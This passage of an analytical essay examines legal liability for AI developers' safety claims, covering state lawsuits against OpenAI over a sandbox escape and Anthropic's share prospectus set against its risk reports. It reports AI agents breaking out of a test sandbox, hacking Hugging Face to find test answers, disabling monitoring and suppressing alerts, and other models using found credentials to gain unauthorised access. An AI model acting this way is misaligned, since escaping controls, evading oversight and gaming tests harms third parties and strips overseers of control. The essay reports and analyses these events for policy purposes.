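- OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. This is also general, but parents could reasonably rely on it, and evidence of serious harm to teenagers could contradict it.
- OpenAI said that its ChatGPT agent beat people "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. This is the most specific, since an outsider could try to repeat the comparison.

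Florida cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. The study is some evidence against a general claim of reliability, but it also covered other chatbots and does not contradict the claim about data science.

Florida also says that an advertising campaign showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm did not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong. Under consumer protection law, a state can challenge the overall impression an advertisement creates, so vague language protects a company less than it would in a shareholder suit.

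Florida's allegations remain unproven. When California sued in November, news reports mentioned the Florida case but no ruling on Altman's personal liability. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were by then suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused to children and adults. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

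### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models ran as AI agents, using software tools with little human direction, and were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a testing environment isolated from the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they found a flaw in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

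Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, so the attack does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But it suggests that a safeguard which depends on long-range autonomy will apply to more and more models.

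### The assurances that California disputes

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by summarizing what OpenAI had told the public. The table pairs each assurance with the allegation that most directly contradicts it.

| OpenAI's assurance, in the state's summary | What the state alleges | Specific or general |
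|---|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | It missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | General, but a single unwatched period would disprove "constant" |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments | General, but an outsider with access to the records could check "throughout" |
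| It monitored its models robustly | Agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | General |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | General, but any breakout is evidence against it |

California is now trying to disprove the assurance about "appropriate safeguards", which is almost the same as the boilerplate sentence that Larch-4's developer could have published. In the illustrative model, such a sentence had a 0.2% chance of proving false, on the assumption that vague wording is hard to disprove.

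Each of the four assurances would score zero on Hope and colleagues' measure. But a general statement is still risky if it is absolute. The words "constant" and "throughout" don't tell a reader what OpenAI did, yet a single exception would make a statement that uses them false. Pao and colleagues warned companies about such words.

OpenAI could argue that removing the filters was appropriate, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. It would probably have more difficulty showing that oversight was constant if another company had to tell it about the attack. The opening of the complaint also paraphrases OpenAI's assurances without quoting them, so the company may be able to show that its original wording was more careful.

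The most damaging figure, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI itself. The company told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, and some of the incidents may have been minor. Bonta said the 80 involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", in remarks that Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes from CNBC.

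Bonta's office requested the figure and got it. The office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The subpoena gave the state much more power than the Office of Emergency Services has under SB 53. Even so, the state alleges that OpenAI mostly sent public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages with "high-level descriptions" of incidents. A subpoena can still produce boilerplate if the recipient is willing to risk a lawsuit.

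### Why California used older laws

The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code, which lets a public body act against a public nuisance. Xinhua describes a public nuisance as interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people.

Neither the caption nor the introduction of the complaint mentions SB 53. The state could still rely on it, because a plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the Preparedness Framework, the alleged conduct is very close to what SB 53 forbids.

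SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the whole case. Its incident-reporting rules did not cover the attack, KQED explains, because they apply only to death, injury or catastrophic harm, and they exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Its false-statement clause applies to statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its own framework, so it might not cover general assurances about sandboxes. California could argue that a weak sandbox makes a catastrophe more likely, but OpenAI could reply that the state was stretching a law about mass deaths to cover five datasets. OpenAI could also use the good-faith exception.

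The older laws avoid most of these problems. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) quotes the state's explanation that OpenAI's technology may be new but laws against deception and harm to the public are not.

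California can also ask for more than a penalty, and it wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the practices, give up any profits from them and repay money it obtained improperly. The penalty looks small, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

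The total could be far higher if the court counted each time OpenAI made a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, which had distributed misleading material about pelvic implants many thousands of times. In the illustrative model, counting this way makes L much larger for a slogan a company repeats widely than for a sentence in one technical report.

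### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) includes a fuller version of the statement, in which the company says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further incidents.

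The comparison with other developers could help OpenAI defend its testing, since a judge may hesitate to call a practice unfair if the whole industry struggles with it. It does little to answer the deception claim, because if every developer has trouble containing its models, OpenAI had more reason not to promise that its sandboxes would hold. The disclosures after July are also a weak defence of OpenAI's earlier public statements, though they may persuade a judge that the company does not need a court order to improve.

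OpenAI has a stronger point about being singled out. When KQED reported on the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a containment failure, but others may have had failures they did not disclose. Such developers may have avoided attention, while California has sued a company that disclosed 27 incidents. However, Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

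### Checking, writing less and promising less

Other developers could respond to these cases by checking their claims more carefully. Before publishing a promise of "constant oversight", Larch-5's developer could ask the people who ran the tests whether anyone had monitored them overnight. It would also have to ask again later, because a description of a sandbox may be accurate when a company writes it but misleading after a model first escapes. Baxter's warnings similarly stayed the same while its risks changed.

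If the check showed that the claim was false, the developer could publish something like this:

> We switch off our models' safety filters during hacking tests. Software checks the test network every hour for unexpected connections, but nobody watches it overnight.

A state would struggle to argue that the sentence was misleading, and readers could object to the gap in oversight before an agent escaped because of it. But the state could still bring a nuisance claim and use the sentence as evidence that the developer knew its oversight was weak. The developer would be safest if it hired a night shift and said so in its disclosure.

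Hiring staff is expensive, so the developer's lawyers may prefer to write less. Suppose California wins, and the lawyers decide that a generic assurance now has a higher chance of proving false than the 0.2% in the illustrative model. A checked, specific sentence has a net cost of $15,000. With a $1 million penalty, the generic sentence becomes more expensive than that once its chance of proving false exceeds 1.5%.

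Making vague claims riskier would encourage specificity if the developer had to choose between a vague claim and a specific one. But if it can avoid the risk by leaving the subject out, it could delete its vague claims instead. SB 53 limits such omissions in the frameworks it requires, but not in blog posts.

The California suit gives lawyers a reason to suggest that developers stop publishing reports of their own failures. That would be a much greater loss to readers than the deletion of slogans about robust monitoring, which would matter little. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled its monitoring, as well as a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less evidence if OpenAI had published neither.

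However, Bonta also blamed OpenAI for disclosing too little. If OpenAI had listed all 80 incidents, its public and private figures would have matched, removing part of the case that it had concealed incidents. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk of providing extra evidence depends on how likely the attorney general is to find out anyway. OpenAI could expect questions after such a public attack, but a developer whose agents had escaped without damaging anyone else's systems might reasonably expect none.

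Developers could also promise less, and the law makes this easy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a cautious lawyer would add a second condition to every safeguard before the next release. According to KQED, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. The California suit cannot have caused those changes, because they came before it.

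Consumer protection law does little to stop this retreat. A developer that replaces "constant oversight" with "periodic oversight" may be telling the truth, and a state cannot sue it for deception just because the new promise is weaker. A nuisance claim could still address unsafe testing, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In August, OpenAI called for California's law to require monitoring of new models during development, Fortune (2026) reported. That remedy is more direct because a developer could not avoid the duty by promising less.

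## Anthropic's share prospectus compared with its safety reports

California's case against OpenAI relies partly on a gap between what the company told investigators and what it told the public. A share offering allows a similar comparison, because a developer must describe its risks again in a document that carries much stricter liability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, before an initial public offering planned for later in November. The company had published a long risk report in August, and its system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November.

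About three weeks before the prospectus appeared, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. The State of AI said that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to describe it in a document signed by its officers and directors.

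### Liability for a prospectus

The prospectus is part of a registration statement, so section 11 of the Securities Act applies to it. Buyers of the shares can sue without proving intent if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material error or left out a material fact that SEC rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled.

Once buyers prove a material error, the company has few defences beyond showing that something else caused their loss. Every director and everyone who signed is personally liable too, including the chief executive and the chief financial officer. These people can avoid liability by proving due diligence, meaning they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text. In 1968 a federal judge held the directors of BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, liable for a false prospectus, including an outside director who had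 relied on assurances from the company's officers.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires a prosecutor to prove what an executive knew when signing a certificate, while section 11 requires the executive to prove that he or she checked. Section 11 therefore gives executives a strong reason to ask questions, although insurers usually pay if the answers turn out to be wrong. The 1995 safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use it to defend forecasts in its prospectus, but courts can still apply the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

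Damages depend on how far the shares fall. If a developer sells $5 billion of shares and a material error causes a 2% fall, buyers lose $100 million, or 100 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. In the illustrative model, an L of that size would normally give the developer a strong incentive to be vague. After $15,000 of checks, the specific sentence would cost $815,000 more than the vague one and bring a benefit of $10,000.

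But if SEC rules required the detail, leaving it out could cost $100 million as well. The developer would then prefer to be specific if the chance of paying for the omission exceeded about 0.8%. With both penalties at $1 million, the threshold would be 1.3%, so a larger penalty slightly favours specific disclosure here. This applies only to details that matter to investors, and Larch-4's wet-lab score might not be one of them.

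No director faces section 11 liability for the August risk report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that chooses most of the company's directors. It can request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Loss of control

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company said such models could also undermine its safety research or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". It added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their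 alignment might decline.

These warnings are alarming, but they contain no names, dates or figures. Anthropic was more specific about past incidents. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

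The August report was 186 pages long and covered the period up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic used it to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The report also described eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

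Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had revealed so much, but he did not share its confidence that it would notice serious misbehaviour. He pointed out that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a later review.

### AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the two ways the company can meet it. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other has three parts:

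- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two.
- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

In the public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

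METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, just as it would be true for Larch-4's developer to describe a score of 39.4% as below its 40% threshold. Readers would have learned more from "roughly two", as METR suggested.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Their doubts would help Anthropic if anyone called the August wording a half-truth, but Anthropic could have published those doubts along with the estimate.

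Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising its prospectus:

1. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice "a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards.
2. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported.
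3. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not by what it had seen from current models.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the last amendment, says Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the amendment about the company's overall progress.

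Anthropic's policy allows a decision based on expectations, and the company gave a reason for needing one. It told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof may take precautions too late. This is a good reason to act on a forecast, but it does not explain why the amendment omits the forecast itself, including which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects and when.

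The wording may also have suited Anthropic's lawyers. Faster research is a risk to the public but could be good news for shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its next models. Understating the acceleration could therefore conceal a danger, and overstating it could look like AI washing. A decision based on expectations is hard to prove wrong either way, though under *Omnicare* investors could still sue if Anthropic did not believe it or left out important facts about its basis.

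On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not worked on its assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

### What Anthropic redacted

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

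Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which readers would need to judge the decision of 10 November.

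The reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from such forecasts which research methods were working. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing number. METR negotiated a useful safeguard, the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether any of METR's findings depended on it.

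By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an October review of the August report's section on misalignment, although it had the right to veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report, so there may have been less to hide.

### Commitments to pause

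In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy its unilateral commitment to pause development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in June the company argued that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

The August report said Anthropic would not release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than its best public one, but was not slowing development broadly. The prospectus warned that capabilities might "advance more rapidly" than the company's safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals only if its competitors did too.

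Meeting the research threshold does not require Anthropic to stop either. Under its policy, Anthropic instead plans to monitor people and AI systems inside the company more closely, do more security research and systematically test its models' alignment. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following … unilaterally". Greater liability could not have made the prospectus more specific about when Anthropic would pause, because the company no longer promised to do so.

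### Counting the details

The table counts details in ten passages that journalists and other commentators quoted or summarised. The names counted are those of models, people and organisations. A group of similar incidents counts once, and a figure that is also a threshold counts in both columns. The count is a minimum where a commentator summarised the passage.

| Subject | Document | Passage | Names | Numbers | Thresholds | Past events |
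|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Prospectus, 26 October | Misaligned models could undermine research or escape the company's controls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | Prospectus, 26 October | Four models gained access to outside systems | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of control | August risk report | Risk raised to "low" after cybersecurity incidents; eight routes to catastrophe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
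| AI-accelerated research | August risk report | Speed-up below a factor of 2; three models' scores on a test of replacing researchers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| AI-accelerated research | Prospectus, 26 October | Might not notice an acceleration until afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-accelerated research | Prospectus, 2 November | Might imminently meet the threshold; had missed an acceleration before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
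| AI-accelerated research | System card, 9 November | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI-accelerated research | Prospectus, 10 November | Had met the threshold, based on expected progress | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pauses | August risk report | Would not release Model 2; not slowing down broadly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pauses | Prospectus, 26 October | Capabilities might outpace safety measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

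The four passages from the safety documents contain five names and five numbers, while the six from the prospectus contain no names and one number. The prospectus passages contain more past events, three to one. Most of the difference in numbers comes from the test of replacing researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Commentators choose striking passages, so a different selection could easily change the totals.

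### Why the documents differ

Liability could explain this pattern. In the Ninth Circuit, where Anthropic has its headquarters, a company risks a lawsuit if it describes a past event as something that might happen, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to mention the break-ins. They had less reason to include a test score, which could be wrong and whose absence few investors would notice. However, the prospectus became more specific about AI-accelerated research with each amendment, while Anthropic's liability stayed the same.

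Three Anthropic documents also describe how much of the company's code its models write. In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The August report put this at a large majority, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models write "a large and growing share of our code". The wording became vaguer as the share sale approached, but Anthropic had already dropped the percentage in the August report, which section 11 does not cover.

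The June figure also came three days after Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus, a step it announced at the time (Anthropic, 2026). Preparing to sell shares therefore did not by itself stop the company from publishing numbers.

Concern about competitors explains the missing forecasts at least as well as concern about liability does. Anthropic also removed them from METR's assessment, which is not a securities filing, and gave competition as its reason. Hope and colleagues suggested the same motive for vague risk factors at companies that spend heavily on research.

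The prospectus and the safety reports also have different readers. Investors want to know how a catastrophe would affect the company, which is why Anthropic warned them that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover one. A safety researcher is more likely to want Model 2's score. Anthropic was also blunter with the general public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its June warning that misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". In the prospectus, Anthropic said it "may lose visibility across certain processes". The June warning is more frightening, but neither statement contains a detail that a reader could check.

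Much of the change in the statements about research is probably due to timing, since the August report covered events up to mid-July and Anthropic had more data by November. METR's review appeared between the two amendments and may have influenced the second. But three days before METR published, Anthropic had written that it might soon meet the threshold, and both were studying the same internal evidence. SEC staff may also have asked for changes. Rijo describes the first amendment as mainly an update to the financial statements, and any comment letters from the SEC should eventually become public.

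Lack of space is a poor explanation for leaving out three test scores, since Mills reports that the risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The length suggests that Anthropic wanted to warn investors of everything, including human extinction, a dispute with the Pentagon and damage to Amodei's reputation. A company that lists so many dangers is less likely to omit the one that occurs, but it can still describe each of them vaguely.

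Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger and was mostly boilerplate. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Anthropic disclosed risks that few companies would mention but gave few figures for them.

One company's documents can show that section 11 did not prevent the company from admitting past failures or announcing that it had met a safety threshold, but not what it would have written under weaker liability. Anthropic is also an unusual case because it has built its reputation partly on warning about AI.

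The public prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, would allow a second comparison. Its risk factors changed after SEC staff questioned them in comment letters, so the final version reflects both liability and the letters. SpaceX's first draft would be better to compare with xAI's safety reports, because its lawyers wrote it before they had seen any comments.
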